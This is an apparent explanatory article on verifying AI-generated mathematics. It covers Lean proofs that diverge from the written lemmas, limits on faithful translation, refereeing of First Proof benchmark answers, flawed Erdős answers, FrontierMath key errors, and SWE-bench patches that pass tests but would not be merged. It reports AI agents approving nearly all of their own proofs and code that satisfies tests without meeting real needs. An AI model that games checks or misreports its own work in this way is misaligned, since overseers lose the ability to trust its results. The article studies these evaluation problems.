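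The paper's argument runs roughly as follows, ignoring constant factors.

1. Write *F* as a sum of waves, one for each pair of whole numbers *k*, where a larger |*k*| means faster oscillation. The constant wave is absent because *F* averages to zero. If the first *m* + 4 derivatives of *F* are bounded, the size of each wave is at most 1/(1 + |*k*|)^(*m* + 4).
2. Reversing *N* divides each wave by a number that may be small. This can enlarge the wave by a factor of up to 1 + |*k*|.
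3. Taking *m* derivatives can enlarge it by a further factor of up to (1 + |*k*|)^*m*.
4. Each wave therefore contributes at most 1/(1 + |*k*|)³ to the result.
5. The number of pairs with |*k*| close to *r* is proportional to *r*. Adding up their contributions gives a sum like *r* × 1/*r*³, or 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, which is finite.

With only *m* + 3 derivatives, the last sum would be 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which grows without limit, so this method needs at least four extra derivatives. The Lean proof uses one extra derivative in reversing *N*, then applies a general result that uses four more. That makes five, one more than it needed, and the final sum becomes 1 + 1/8 + 1/27 + …, which is also finite.

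The difference is large for some functions. If a wave oscillates 100 times across the square, taking a derivative multiplies its size by 2π × 100, or about 628, so the bound with five derivatives is hundreds of times weaker than the bound with four, ignoring constants.

The Lean proof reaches the final theorem using the weaker bound, so the mismatch matters only to somebody who wants the four-derivative bound. It gives little reason to doubt the written lemma, since the steps above are a standard argument. A comparator could have revealed the mismatch if somebody had written the paper's lemma into a challenge file, as people do for main theorems.

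A second, deeper mismatch concerns a bound on an integral involving the difference in pressure between two solutions, which the paper uses to show that the solutions are the same. The written bound uses only a measure of the difference in velocity, but the Lean bound also depends on how quickly that difference varies in space. The paper cites a published theorem about certain operators, whereas the Lean proof uses a more elementary fact but needs an extra derivative. The Lean bound is stronger in one respect, because it holds at every moment in the relevant period, rather than at almost every moment.

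Bastounis and colleagues asked ChatGPT-6 about these two passages, and it described each discrepancy in just over three minutes. They still had to compare the text and code by hand, which they call delicate and very time-consuming. They expect to find similar mismatches in OpenAI's related proof about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without internal friction, but their examination of it is only preliminary.

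### The limits of automatic translation

A safer translator would check that its Lean code means the same as the text, and would refuse to translate any passage without a clear meaning. Bastounis and colleagues prove that no program can always do this. In their example, a textbook lists polynomials with whole-number coefficients and picks one, *p*(*n*, *x*₁, …, *x*ₖ). It defines *n*\* as the smallest natural number *n* for which *p* = 0 has no solution in natural numbers *x*₁, …, *x*ₖ. It then sets *r* = 1/(*n*\* + 1) and states that (*r* + 1)² = *r*² + 2*r* + 1.

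The algebra holds for any number *r*, but *r* may not exist. If the polynomial is *x*₁ + *x*₂ − *n*, the equation has a solution for every *n*, namely *x*₁ = *n* and *x*₂ = 0. There is then no smallest *n* without a solution, so the textbook has not defined *r*. Lean can still accept a translation, because its function for the smallest member of a set of natural numbers returns 0 when the set is empty. *r* is then 1, and the algebra holds. Mathlib's statement of the Riemann hypothesis excludes the point 1 to avoid a similar problem.

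A faithful translator would need to know whether *n*\* exists. For a given *n*, showing that the equation has no solution means ruling out infinitely many combinations of *x*₁, …, *x*ₖ. No program can do this in every case, for essentially the same reason that no program can always tell whether another program will stop (the *halting problem*).

Suppose a machine could solve the halting problem. It could test *n* = 0, 1, 2 and so on until it found *n*\*, but if *n*\* did not exist, it would search forever. Bastounis and colleagues prove that when *k* is at least 9, no method would let this machine answer correctly for every polynomial. More complicated definitions make the problem harder, without limit, so the researchers describe faithful translation as harder than any computational problem.

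This is true of a translator that has to give the right answer for every possible text, but a practical translator doesn't have to do that. It could require a proof that *n*\* exists before using it, and stop if there is none. It would be incomplete, because it would sometimes reject a passage that has a clear meaning, but it would not make this mistake. In ordinary papers, mathematicians usually prove that the objects they define exist, so this rule might reject few meaningful passages. Similarly, people have proved that particular programs work, even though the halting problem is undecidable.

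The theorem also does not explain the mismatches in the Navier–Stokes proof. The paper's four derivatives and the Lean code's five are both clear, and the code uses five because OpenAI's system only had to find a valid proof of the final theorem. Developers could prevent such mismatches by also requiring a proof of each lemma as the paper states it.

A project that Meta announced in spring 2026 provides better evidence of the practical difficulty. Its researchers reported translating 26 mathematics textbooks into about 500,000 lines of Lean, with other AI models doing most of the checks for faithfulness. Bastounis and colleagues quote several Lean users who then examined the results. Meta claimed in its paper that the system had formalised 56% of the target statements in one book, but Jack McCarthy could not find one without a fatal error. Brian Nugent looked at the algebraic geometry and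 found that the system had succeeded only with results already in Mathlib. These few readers judged only parts of the library and did not measure an error rate, but their findings suggest that AI checks of faithfulness can fail badly.

### From certified to understood

On the day of the Riemann announcement, the mathematician Terence Tao ranked three new results by how well people had "digested" them. His ranking, from *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), is as follows.

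1. The most digested is a proof by Alpöge, Tristan Buckmaster and Matei Coiculescu that solutions of the Euler equations can blow up without an outside force. It has a human-readable paper and a Lean version.
2. Next is a proof by Alpöge and Buckmaster of the same thing for the Navier–Stokes equations. It also has a paper and a Lean version. The strategy is broadly clear: construct an approximate solution numerically, then show that an exact one lies nearby. But the paper still needs a proper write-up.
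3. Last is the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which had only a Lean proof. A very early look suggested that it draws on a large part of modern number theory.

All three results relied heavily on AI and had Lean proofs, so their positions on the list reflect how well people understood them, not how thoroughly a computer had checked them. People can now be confident in a result long before they understand it. Torres cites Quanta's prediction that mathematicians will probably accept the Riemann proof before anyone understands it.

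Once a proof is certified, mathematicians can immediately use the result. Many theorems in number theory assume the generalised Riemann hypothesis, and those that need it only for Dirichlet L-functions no longer depend on an unproved conjecture. One of them, published by Gary Miller in 1976, guarantees that a certain fast test for prime numbers never gives a wrong answer. Other theorems need a broader version of the hypothesis, which Alpöge's theorem does not prove. Christopher Hooley, for example, assumed a broader version in 1967 to prove a conjecture of Emil Artin about remainders, so his result is still conditional.

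A certificate does not supply the ideas that made many people want a proof. Bastounis and colleagues considered this case in October, before the Riemann proof existed. They accepted that a purely formal proof would be useful, because people want to know whether the hypothesis is true. But they argued that it would be worth less than a readable one, because mathematicians hope to apply a proof's methods to other questions and are unlikely to read millions of lines of code to find them. They quote a September declaration, initiated by 25 Fields medallists, which calls solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for the primary goal of understanding.

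Mathematicians continue to study a question after they know the answer. A month before the Riemann announcement, a proof appeared that ruled out Siegel zeros, a hypothetical kind of exception to the generalised Riemann hypothesis. Tao (2026) sketched that proof on his blog, and the next day, in *An experimental AI-math challenge*, he invited readers to use AI to explore other arguments that might rule out Siegel zeros. He wanted to try ways of using AI that add to human understanding rather than replace it.

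A proof that mathematicians can read and study may still be wrong. On the same day as Alpöge's release, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. An expert, Brian Conrad, had been reading it for months. According to Torres, about eight hours later Vakil added that several people had reported problems found with the help of AI models. Alpöge's code, by contrast, gave mathematicians certainty that the proof worked but no argument they could study.

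People can also study the Lean code. *Riemann-rev*, a project for reading the proof, has produced an illustrated guide, *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), which divides the argument into fourteen components. Almost all the difficulty lies in one estimate, an upper limit on certain sums over the primes. The rest of the argument shows that a zero in the wrong place would break that limit. Lean has checked this part separately, with the estimate as an explicit assumption. A reader can therefore learn how the conclusion follows from the estimate before trying to understand the estimate itself.

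On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a much shorter version of the proof. It has about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length. They also produced a more readable edition of 300,000 lines. The theorem statements stayed the same, so the comparator could confirm that the shorter proof established the same results without anyone having to understand the old one. This is an advantage of formal proofs, because editors can easily introduce errors when they simplify a long written argument. But even the 76,000-line Lean version is far from an explanation of the proof.

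Turning the code into an explanation brings back the problem in the Navier–Stokes case. An AI model could write a fluent account of the Riemann proof that contains a false step, and readers might trust it because Lean had certified the theorem. Bastounis and colleagues think this would be worse than having no written proof, because mathematicians would misunderstand why the theorem is true. Rubinstein's unfinished guide, which he wrote with the help of three AI systems, reduces this risk by identifying what it takes from the Lean code and listing what remains to be written.

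## Checking by expert readers

More than half of the papers in OpenAI's October release had no Lean code, like nearly all papers by human mathematicians. People accept such results because specialists have read the argument and found nothing seriously wrong.

A journal sends a paper to one or more specialists, called referees, and asks them whether the result is correct, new and worth publishing. Referees usually work out the proof's strategy first, then concentrate on the steps where that kind of strategy might fail and skim what looks routine. They can also notice problems that proof checkers don't test for, such as a theorem that is weaker than its title suggests, or missing credit for earlier work, which the Yang–Mills committee found.

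Referees who read this way can accept a wrong proof or reject a correct one. They are most likely to miss an error in a part they skim, such as a slip in a long calculation or a citation of a theorem that proves slightly less than the author needs. AI models often make both mistakes, according to Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*. The models also sound confident when they are wrong, so a referee cannot treat tone as a sign of care. A small slip can do a lot of damage, as the sign error behind OpenAI's three withdrawn papers did.

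### The Kepler conjecture

In 1611 Johannes Kepler claimed that no arrangement of equal spheres fills more of the available space than the pyramid grocers use to stack oranges, which fills about 74%. Thomas Hales announced a proof in 1998. It combined a few hundred pages of text with gigabytes of computer programs and data, because it divides the problem into thousands of cases and settles them by calculation.

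The *Annals of Mathematics* gave the proof to a panel of twelve referees. After about four years, the panel reported that it was 99% certain the proof was right but could not certify it. The referees had found no fatal error in the text, but they could not check all the computer calculations and had run out of energy. The journal published the paper in 2005 anyway. The 99% expressed the referees' confidence, and nobody could measure their actual error rate because there was no set of similar proofs to test them on.

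Hales responded by organising a formal proof, which his team finished in 2014. It used two proof assistants, HOL Light and Isabelle, according to Jiang and colleagues, and Hales puts its length at about 500,000 lines. The formal proof covers the calculations that the referees could not verify, and anyone can rerun it. But it follows a reorganised version of the argument, so it confirms the theorem without verifying every page that the panel read.

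### First Proof's third batch

The First Proof project provides the most detailed evidence on how referees judge AI-written mathematics. The mathematicians who run it collect problems from their colleagues' research, each with a complete but unpublished solution. AI systems therefore cannot look up the answer, but the organisers know that one exists.

For the third batch, contributors submitted problems with proofs of at most twelve pages. First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026) explains that all submissions went through a first round of refereeing before the editors chose ten. Between 2 and 5 October 2026, the organisers gave five AI systems one attempt at each problem, with 24 hours per system and no human help. First Proof's summary of the results (2026) reports that thirty experts met at Carnegie Mellon University on 8 and 9 October to grade the solutions. The review was double blind,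 so the referees did not know which system had written which solution.

Two or three referees read each submission and gave it separate scores for correctness, exposition (how clearly the solution was written) and attribution (whether it credited earlier work). Correctness scores ran from −1 to 1, and a submission counted as correct if its average was at least 0.5. Jiang and colleagues point out that the totals can therefore include proofs with small, easily corrected errors.

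| System | AI models used | Correct out of 10 | Other findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and others | 9 | Cost $1,888; adequate citations in 7 solutions |
| GPT-6 Astra | Itself, with one call per problem | 7 | Cost $36; adequate citations in 4 solutions |
| MerLean | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol | 4 | Could search the web, as could the two systems above |
| Siege | Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 | Submitted only 5 solutions |
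| Humanize | Kimi K3, whose weights anyone can download | 0 | Cost about $2,000; major errors in every submission |

Each problem was solved by at least one system, including the one that ProofCouncil missed. Ten problems are too few to rank the systems precisely, and the difference between solving nine and solving seven could be luck. ProofCouncil, MerLean and Humanize are *harnesses*, software that calls AI models many times and checks their work. A harness does not always help, since MerLean scored lower than a single call to one of its own models.

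The separate scores show that a correct proof can be hard to read. ProofCouncil received full marks for exposition on four problems, but about a third of its solutions had a negative average exposition score. Poor writing makes refereeing less reliable, because a reader who struggles to follow an argument is more likely to miss a gap in it.

The organisers introduced negative scores in this batch to encourage systems to give no answer instead of a wrong one, because reading a wrong proof takes experts' time. Suppose a right answer scores 1, a wrong one −1 and a blank 0. An answer with probability *p* of being right has an expected score of *p* − (1 − *p*), or 2*p* − 1, so a system should submit it only if *p* is above one half. Siege left five problems blank, which saved the referees a lot of reading. But only three of its five submissions were correct, so those were no more reliable than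 GPT-6 Astra's.

A score of nine out of ten does not by itself show superhuman performance. People had already solved all ten problems. There is also no human baseline, because First Proof did not give the problems to other mathematicians under the same conditions. Probably no single mathematician could solve nine problems from such different fields in a day. However, each contributor had solved a problem in their own field, and a claim that an AI outperforms specialists would have to be tested against people like them.

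The referees' job was also easier than usual because they graded answers to well-posed problems with short, known solutions. A referee reading a 300-page proof of an open conjecture has no such solution to compare it with.

### The three batches compared

The first batch, in February 2026, was an informal experiment. *First Proof* (2026) set out ten research questions, and the organisers posted encrypted answers so that they could later show they had known them in advance. Anyone could try the questions with an AI system, and participants were asked to share complete transcripts. The mathematician Daniel Litt told Scientific American that the models together had solved "maybe eight" of the problems, but had also produced thousands of pages of garbage. The organisers learned how hard it can be to check such answers.

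The second batch was more tightly controlled. Neither the people running the tests nor the referees knew which system was which, according to Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences. Referees used four grades, much like a journal's: essentially flawless, minor revisions, major revisions and reject. The first two counted as a pass. When referees called for minor or major revisions, they also recorded whether the problem was a mathematical mistake or inadequate citation.

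| | First batch | Second batch | Third batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI systems | Any that participants chose | 4 | 5 |
| Grading | Informal | Four grades, as at a journal | Separate scores for correctness, exposition and attribution |
| Best single system | No official figure | 6 or 7 | 9 |
| Problems solved by at least one system | About 8 | 7 | 10 |

In the second batch, a system from ETH Zurich passed six problems, systems from UCLA and OpenAI passed five each, and a Princeton system passed one. These figures come from the editors' decisions, which *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reproduces. First Proof later said that ProofCouncil had improved by two, to nine, which implies seven passes originally. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* gives "six or seven". The difference may be related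 to the sixth problem, on which ETH's system produced no answer.

First Proof describes the results as an improvement. Costs also fell, from $3,200 to $1,888 for ProofCouncil and from $117 to $36 for OpenAI's model. But the problems and the grading changed between batches, so Jiang and colleagues warn against pooling the second and third batches into one success rate. The same changes make it hard to say how much the systems improved.

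### How often referees disagreed

The reproduced table gives each referee's recommendation on all 39 submissions in the second batch, so it also shows how far the referees agreed. They were unanimous on whether a submission should pass in 38 cases. The exception was UCLA's answer to a problem in combinatorial topology, which the editors passed. One referee had asked only for better citations, another for a minor mathematical correction, and the third for major revisions.

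Referees agreed much less about small errors. In nine of the 17 submissions that passed, at least one referee asked for a mathematical correction. In eight of those nine, another referee reported no mathematical problem. Referees asked for a correction in only 12 of the 24 reports on the nine submissions.

A single referee therefore seems to miss about half of the small errors that some referee finds. If referees miss errors independently, the chance that three of them all miss such an error is 1/8. The true miss rate may be higher, because errors every referee missed do not appear in the data, or lower, because some referees may have noticed a slip and considered it too trivial to mention. The referees may also have influenced each other. Gilbert, in *First Proof, Second Proof*, describes a plan to bring the experts to the test site for two days of grading, which would have given them a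 chance to talk.

*Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) reports far less agreement. To build a set of refereed proofs for testing AI error-finders, the researchers dropped one system whose proofs were full of errors and kept only the submissions on which the referees agreed. That left 16 of the remaining 29 submissions, of which 13 were flawed and 3 were correct. The published recommendations give the same numbers if "correct" means that every referee called the proof flawless and "flawed" means that every referee failed it. Agreement was therefore low mostly because many proofs were right apart from small defects.

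In the third batch, a submission could count as correct even if one of its three referees thought it wrong, because scores of 1, 1 and −0.5 average exactly 0.5.

Some groups have graded their own systems on the same problems without referees. *Continual Graph Memory* credits its system, Ansatz, with nine full solutions in each of the last two batches. For the third batch, a language model compared the system's conclusions with the published answers. This is only a proxy check, because a faulty proof can reach the right conclusion. The scores are not comparable with those from First Proof's referees.

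The same work also shows why authors should not referee their own results. In one experiment, the AI agents that wrote the proofs also reviewed them and rejected only 3 of 831 results. A separate AI verifier then re-examined 206 of the accepted results and rejected 20. The researchers did not choose the 206 at random, and the verifier may have made mistakes, but it was clearly much stricter. Its review also led the researchers to withdraw one of the seven problems they had counted as solved.

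### AI answers to Erdős problems

First Proof's referees could assume that each problem was worded as intended, because its contributor had already solved it. Referees can't assume this for open problems, and in a Google DeepMind case study, misread problems greatly outnumbered useful answers.

DeepMind's researchers ran their AI agent Aletheia on 700 problems that the Erdős website listed as open. An AI check of the written arguments eliminated some candidates, and human experts then read the rest. DeepMind's breakdown covers 200 of the candidates that the experts read.

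| Experts' verdict | Candidates | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 | 68.5% |
| Technically correct, but for a reading of the problem that Erdős did not intend | 50 | 25% |
| Correct for the intended problem | 13 | 6.5% |

Many of the 50 misreadings made the problem trivial. According to Jiang and colleagues, eight of the last 13 problems already had solutions in the literature, which left five solutions that seemed new. Liu's figure, mentioned earlier, is four. Such counts can fall when somebody finds an earlier source.

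Expert readers rejected over 90% of what the AI check had let through. Formal proof could have replaced only part of their work. A proof checker would have caught the 137 flawed arguments, because nobody could have completed them in Lean as they stood. It would have accepted the 50 misreadings if the person or AI system writing the formal statement had misread the problem in the same way. It could not have shown that eight solutions already existed.

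The 13 successes out of 700 are not a success rate for solving open problems. Jiang and colleagues object that some of the 13 solutions were found in the literature, and that nobody had confirmed that all 700 problems were open.

A public list of AI work on Erdős problems also indicates how often earlier solutions turn up. At the end of June 2026, it included 57 problems on which AI had worked largely alone and nobody had found comparable earlier work. In another category of 24 problems, people had found such work only after the AI produced its answer. The list is selective and includes partial and incorrect results, so these numbers don't give a reliable rate, but they suggest that a claim of novelty based on a quick search is often wrong.

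### Specialists with and without help

Mathematicians largely agree on what makes a proof valid. In other fields, expert readers have to judge whether scattered evidence supports a claim, and one experiment suggests that they are unreliable at this when they work alone.

Amazon's *Ground truth is a process, not a dataset* describes an attempt to build a benchmark for AI fact checkers. The researchers recruited specialists with PhD-level knowledge in fields such as computer science, education and public health. Each verified claims from AI-written research reports in their own specialty. The researchers mixed in claims whose correct answers they already knew, without telling the specialists which ones. On these claims, the specialists were right only 60.8% of the time.

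Amazon attributes this to the difficulty of the task rather than a lack of expertise. To verify a single sentence, a reader may have to combine information from several long papers and keep track of the surrounding report. The researchers then changed the specialists' job.

1. An AI fact checker compares its own verdict on a claim with the benchmark's current answer.
2. If the two differ, the fact checker has to submit evidence and a written explanation.
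3. An auditor, who can be a human expert, compares this with the reasons for the current answer.
4. If the challenge is stronger, the auditor changes the benchmark's answer. Only then do the researchers score the fact checker.

After four rounds, accuracy on the hidden claims rose to 90.9%. The same specialists did much better when comparing two specific arguments than when they had to find and interpret the evidence themselves.

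Suppose the claims are yes/no questions and an AI system's mistakes are independent of the specialists'. By the formula in the section on weaker checkers, a perfect system would score 60.8% against labels that are 60.8% accurate, and a system with 90% accuracy would score 58.6%. A benchmark built from these labels would need a very large number of questions to detect that difference of about 2 points. Against the revised labels, the two systems would score 90.9% and 82.7%.

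The experiment does not show how much of the gain came from the AI, because the specialists also looked at the disputed claims again, and some might have corrected their answers without any new evidence. A group that reviewed its own answers without AI would help separate the two effects. The procedure also misses any mistake that the AI also makes, because an auditor sees only the claims on which the AI disagrees. The hidden claims were a safeguard against this, but researchers can include them only where they already know some of the answers.

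Amazon also reports that its fact checker reached 83.4% accuracy on the finished benchmark, against 69.1% for a strong earlier research system. If the same fact checker supplied many of the challenges, the revised labels may have moved towards its answers, which would bias the comparison in its favour.

### A 940-page draft and its AI-assisted readers

AI-assisted readers reported problems in Alessandro Masullo's draft proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis within hours, which shows what AI can add to expert reading of a long proof. But it would be wrong to conclude that AI found in hours what Brian Conrad had missed in months of reading.

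Conrad described the manuscript as still "undergoing major revision", according to Number 10's *Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), a blog post that draws on reporting by Scientific American. He may already have known about some of the problems. Torres notes that Vakil released the draft a year earlier than planned. Conrad explained that after Alpöge's announcement the choice was between showing an unfinished paper and letting an AI company claim the credit first. Many people also read the draft at once after its release, so the comparison between a person and a machine is also affected by the number of readers.

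The episode does show that AI can help readers quickly find possible flaws in a very long argument. If an AI reader wrongly objected to 1% of the pages, it would raise about nine false alarms in 940 pages, and an expert could check them all in far less time than reading the whole draft would take. Finding a real error among the objections would be well worth that time. But if the AI reader finds nothing, the expert learns much less, because nobody knows how many errors such a reader misses in work of this kind.

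Researchers need refereed proofs to measure how often an AI system finds known flaws and how often it raises false alarms, but these proofs are scarce. The set of 16 proofs in *Pseudo-Formalization* is useful for the first measurement because it lists the separate errors that the referees identified. But it contains only three correct proofs, so one false alarm on those would change the estimated false alarm rate by 33 percentage points.

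### Proving the result again

A reader who wants more assurance than refereeing provides can try to prove the result independently. Writing a new proof means justifying steps that a referee might skim because they look plausible. In October OpenAI published a faster method for multiplying large matrices, and outside researchers have since re-proved the result. The method's advantage concerns matrices that grow without limit, so nobody could have confirmed it just by timing a program.

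How much a second proof adds depends on how different it is from the first. Outsiders who follow the original strategy may accept the same false assumption, but if they take another route, both proofs would have to be wrong for the theorem to be in doubt. Even then, the second proof does not show that the first was valid, just as a Lean proof by a different route does not certify a written argument.

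The Komlós conjecture is a good recent example of a result proved by different routes. It states that, for any list of vectors of length at most 1, one can put a plus or minus sign in front of each so that no coordinate of the total exceeds a fixed constant, however many vectors or coordinates there are. *Proving the Komlós conjecture slowly* (2026) describes three main proofs. Guo, Fang and Lu released the first, a technical argument that gave a constant of about 7.5. Akbas and Sra lowered the constant to about 6.9 with another AI-assisted proof. Others then found that the theorem itself could be proved with much less machinery than the first proof had used. Karingula and Lovett gave an elementary proof, and a third approach proves the conjecture with an algorithm.

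Later, simpler proofs of the same result make a hidden error in the first one much less important. They are also easier to referee, because an elementary argument relies on fewer cited theorems and more people can read it. Mathematicians have often simplified important proofs, and doing so is more useful as a check when the first version came from an AI system and few people had followed it.

It can also be persuasive when separate proofs arrive at the same specific number. Jiang and colleagues describe an AI-assisted result that at least 67.25% of the zeros of the Riemann zeta function lie on the line where Riemann expected them and are simple, meaning that they do not coincide with another zero. In September Youness Lamzouri posted a separate proof with the same percentage. Two faulty proofs would be unlikely to arrive at the same percentage unless they shared a method. These two may share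 one, since Lamzouri's proof came after the first result.

Jiang and colleagues caution against describing a later extension or formalisation as an independent repetition of the discovery. The same applies to an exposition. By 19 October, less than two weeks after OpenAI's release, experts had worked through the proof that the zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026). Experts who can explain a proof have read it more thoroughly than most referees would, but they have still followed the original argument. This theorem also had a nine-line formal statement and a Lean proof, so confirming it did not depend on their reading.

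## Benchmark scores from answer keys, tests and graders

Few developers can gather thirty experts for two days to grade ten problems, as First Proof did. Instead, developers mostly rely on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Scoring may involve comparing an answer with a stored one, running it through automatic tests, or having a person or an AI model judge it.

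### FrontierMath Tier 4

FrontierMath is a collection of mostly unpublished mathematics problems from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Its hardest part, Tier 4, appeared in July 2025 with 50 problems. Professors and postdoctoral researchers wrote most of the problems, according to *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (henry, 2026), an article for the Chinese outlet QbitAI. Each author spent a few weeks on a question from their own field, then condensed the result into a problem whose answer a computer can check.

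In Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a model answers by submitting a short program that returns a value, often a whole number or a formula. The model can run code while it works. A correct value earns one point and anything else earns nothing, regardless of the model's reasoning.

This makes grading fast, but a model can score without a proof. When Tier 4 appeared, AI systems had solved only three of its problems across all attempts, and those solutions relied on assumptions that were correct but not properly justified. Jay Pantone of Marquette University, who wrote the last problem that AI solved, said that earlier models had looked for numerical shortcuts, while the successful solution was close to his own.

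Expert mathematicians had vetted the FrontierMath problems, and Epoch originally estimated that 7% had errors, such as a fatally ambiguous question or a wrong stored answer (Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*). But OpenAI noticed more errors than expected while testing its models, and Epoch started an audit in which GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 looked for suspicious problems and mathematicians then reviewed each one. In May 2026, Epoch announced that the review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems (Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page). The revised version, released on 12 June, addressed errors in 42% of them.

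| | Tiers 1–3 | Tier 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Problems before the revision | 300 | 50 |
| Corrected | 123 | 12 |
| Removed | 5 | 7 |
| Problems left | 295 | 43 |
| Share corrected or removed | 43% | 38% |

Errors like these hardly matter while scores are low, but they limit how high a good system can score. If all 19 faulty problems in Tier 4 had wrong stored answers, a system that answered every question correctly would have scored 62%. The audit may also have missed errors. If the mathematicians reviewed only what the AI models had flagged, they would have missed any mistake that both models shared with a problem's author.

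On the revised Tier 4, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 83.0% and Claude Fable 5 scored 90.2%. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026. Two of the 43 problems are public and do not count towards the score, so 97.6% matches 40 correct answers out of 41. Scores from before the revision are not directly comparable because both the questions and the grading changed, as noted on the reference site systems-analysis.ru.

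OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* rounds the score to 98% and describes Tier 4 as saturated, meaning that its scores no longer distinguish the best systems. Epoch also declared the tier saturated, but by a slightly different standard that doesn't require a perfect score from any single model. Astra had solved the last remaining problem, so every problem had now been solved by at least one AI model in at least one attempt.

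OpenAI paid for the creation of FrontierMath and has access to some of the problems, which could cast doubt on its models' scores. In an older version of Tier 4, OpenAI could see 28 of the 48 problems with their solutions, while Epoch AI withheld the other 20. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* newsletter reports that GPT-5 Pro had solved eight problems, including five of the withheld 20. If access made no difference, about three of the eight solved problems would have been withheld ones, so there is no sign that access helped.

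OpenAI's access to some of the problems cannot explain much of Astra's score either. The revision removed seven problems, so at least 13 of the 20 should still be in use, assuming OpenAI has not gained access to more. Astra missed one problem, so it must have solved at least 12 of those 13.

### When the system and the key disagree

Astra's score does not show that it is better than the mathematicians who wrote Tier 4. Their answers are the key, so as a group they score 100% by definition, and a system can at most tie them. A system that disagrees with an author loses the point even if the author is wrong. Astra's one miss could be its own mistake or another error in the key, and the score alone does not show which.

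An answer key can still show that a system is better than people who did not write the key. Epoch estimates that a typical FrontierMath problem takes a researcher in the right field several hours, and the hardest take days. One person probably could not answer 40 such problems from different fields in a week. But a claim that a system outperforms mathematicians in general requires scores from mathematicians who took the test, not just the answer key.

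Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking at the Edge of Human Comprehension*, list four conditions that would make ordinary benchmarks stop working:

- People cannot reliably write questions that are hard enough.
- People cannot verify the reference answers.
- People cannot evaluate a whole answer.
- People cannot tell a hard question from a badly posed one.

The FrontierMath revision suggests that the second and fourth of these had already begun to apply. Experts could still correct the problems, but only after AI had helped them see where to look. Marro and colleagues' solution relies on AI critics, so it belongs with the search for contradictions and errors.

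Some benchmarks avoid the problem by measuring how good a result is instead of comparing it with a reference answer. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) gives the example of AlgoTune, which measures how much an AI system can speed up programs for numerical calculations. If the best human version takes ten seconds and the system's takes five, the system has done better, and nobody had to know beforehand that five seconds was possible. Somebody still has to check that the faster program gives the right output.

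### Problems that nobody has solved

Epoch's other alternative is to use unsolved problems. Its FrontierMath: Open Problems had 50 of them at the end of July 2026. Each comes with a program, called a verifier, that tests proposed solutions.

One problem was to find a Hadamard matrix of order 668, which is a grid of 1s and −1s with 668 rows and 668 columns in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places. A computer can easily check a proposed grid by comparing all 222,778 pairs of rows, but it can't feasibly try every possible grid. Epoch AI marked the problem as solved by AI on its *FrontierMath* page in August, after an Anthropic researcher reported a solution and credited three people and Claude.

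A system that solves such a problem has done something no person is known to have done, so no separate comparison with people is needed. But the method works only for certain kinds of mathematics. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* explains that a verifier can usually test a specific object or algorithm but cannot confirm that no such object exists. Some verifiers accept strong numerical evidence in place of a proof. Epoch removed two problems because their verifiers might not accept correct solutions, which would make those verifiers incomplete in the sense used earlier.

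Epoch does not report percentage scores for these problems. It retires each one after it is solved, and it estimates that 10% to 40% of them cannot be solved in a form that a verifier could check. If the figure is 40%, even a perfect system could solve only 30 of the 50.

Credit is also harder to assign than on benchmarks with answer keys. When a team solved a problem about a symmetry group called M₂₃ with AI's help, Epoch first credited the solution to humans because the AI had not clearly supplied the main ideas. One team member said it would be "practically impossible to draw a sharp line" between the human and AI contributions. In September, Epoch added a "human + AI" label for cases where AI was essential but did not work alone.

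#### The Erdős benchmark

Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) presents a related benchmark that does report scores as percentages. Thomas Bloom, who runs the Erdős problems website, chose 68 problems that he considered important and difficult, all unsolved as of August 2026. A system has to prove or disprove the Lean version of each problem, and a comparator checks the result. Each attempt is limited to $300 and 72 hours.

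GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems (3%), and the other four models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.1, solved none. Astra scored 97.6% on difficult questions with known answers but 3% on these important questions without known answers. Part of this difference comes from the grading, because Tier 4 requires only the final answer while the Erdős benchmark requires a complete formal proof. Epoch mentions an OpenAI solution to another Erdős problem that took 18 pages in English and 1.2 million lines in Lean. The Lean version was that long mostly because Lean's library lacked a theorem that the paper could cite.

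Astra's score of 3% measures what it could do on a certain budget, not the limit of its ability. In further attempts with more money, it solved three more problems, with each solution costing more than $300 (from $363 to $1,384). But spending more did not help with most of the problems. Epoch spent over $220,000 on all the attempts, and 63 of the 68 problems remained unsolved.

The statements themselves are another possible weakness. Google's Formal Conjectures project had already written 50 of them, but AI wrote the other 18, and Epoch was still looking for experts to review those when it published the results.

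### Code that passes its tests

Programming benchmarks usually grade code by running tests. SWE-bench Verified, one of the best known, uses real bug reports and feature requests from public software projects. The system receives the report and the code as it was at the time, and writes a *patch*, a set of changes that should fix the problem. According to Epoch AI, the grader then runs tests that failed before the original fix and should now pass, along with tests that already passed and should still pass.

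Passing tests is only a proxy for what a software project needs. Before a real project adopts a patch, a *maintainer*, someone in charge of its code, reads it and decides whether to merge it into the main version. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, compared test results with maintainers' decisions in *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026).

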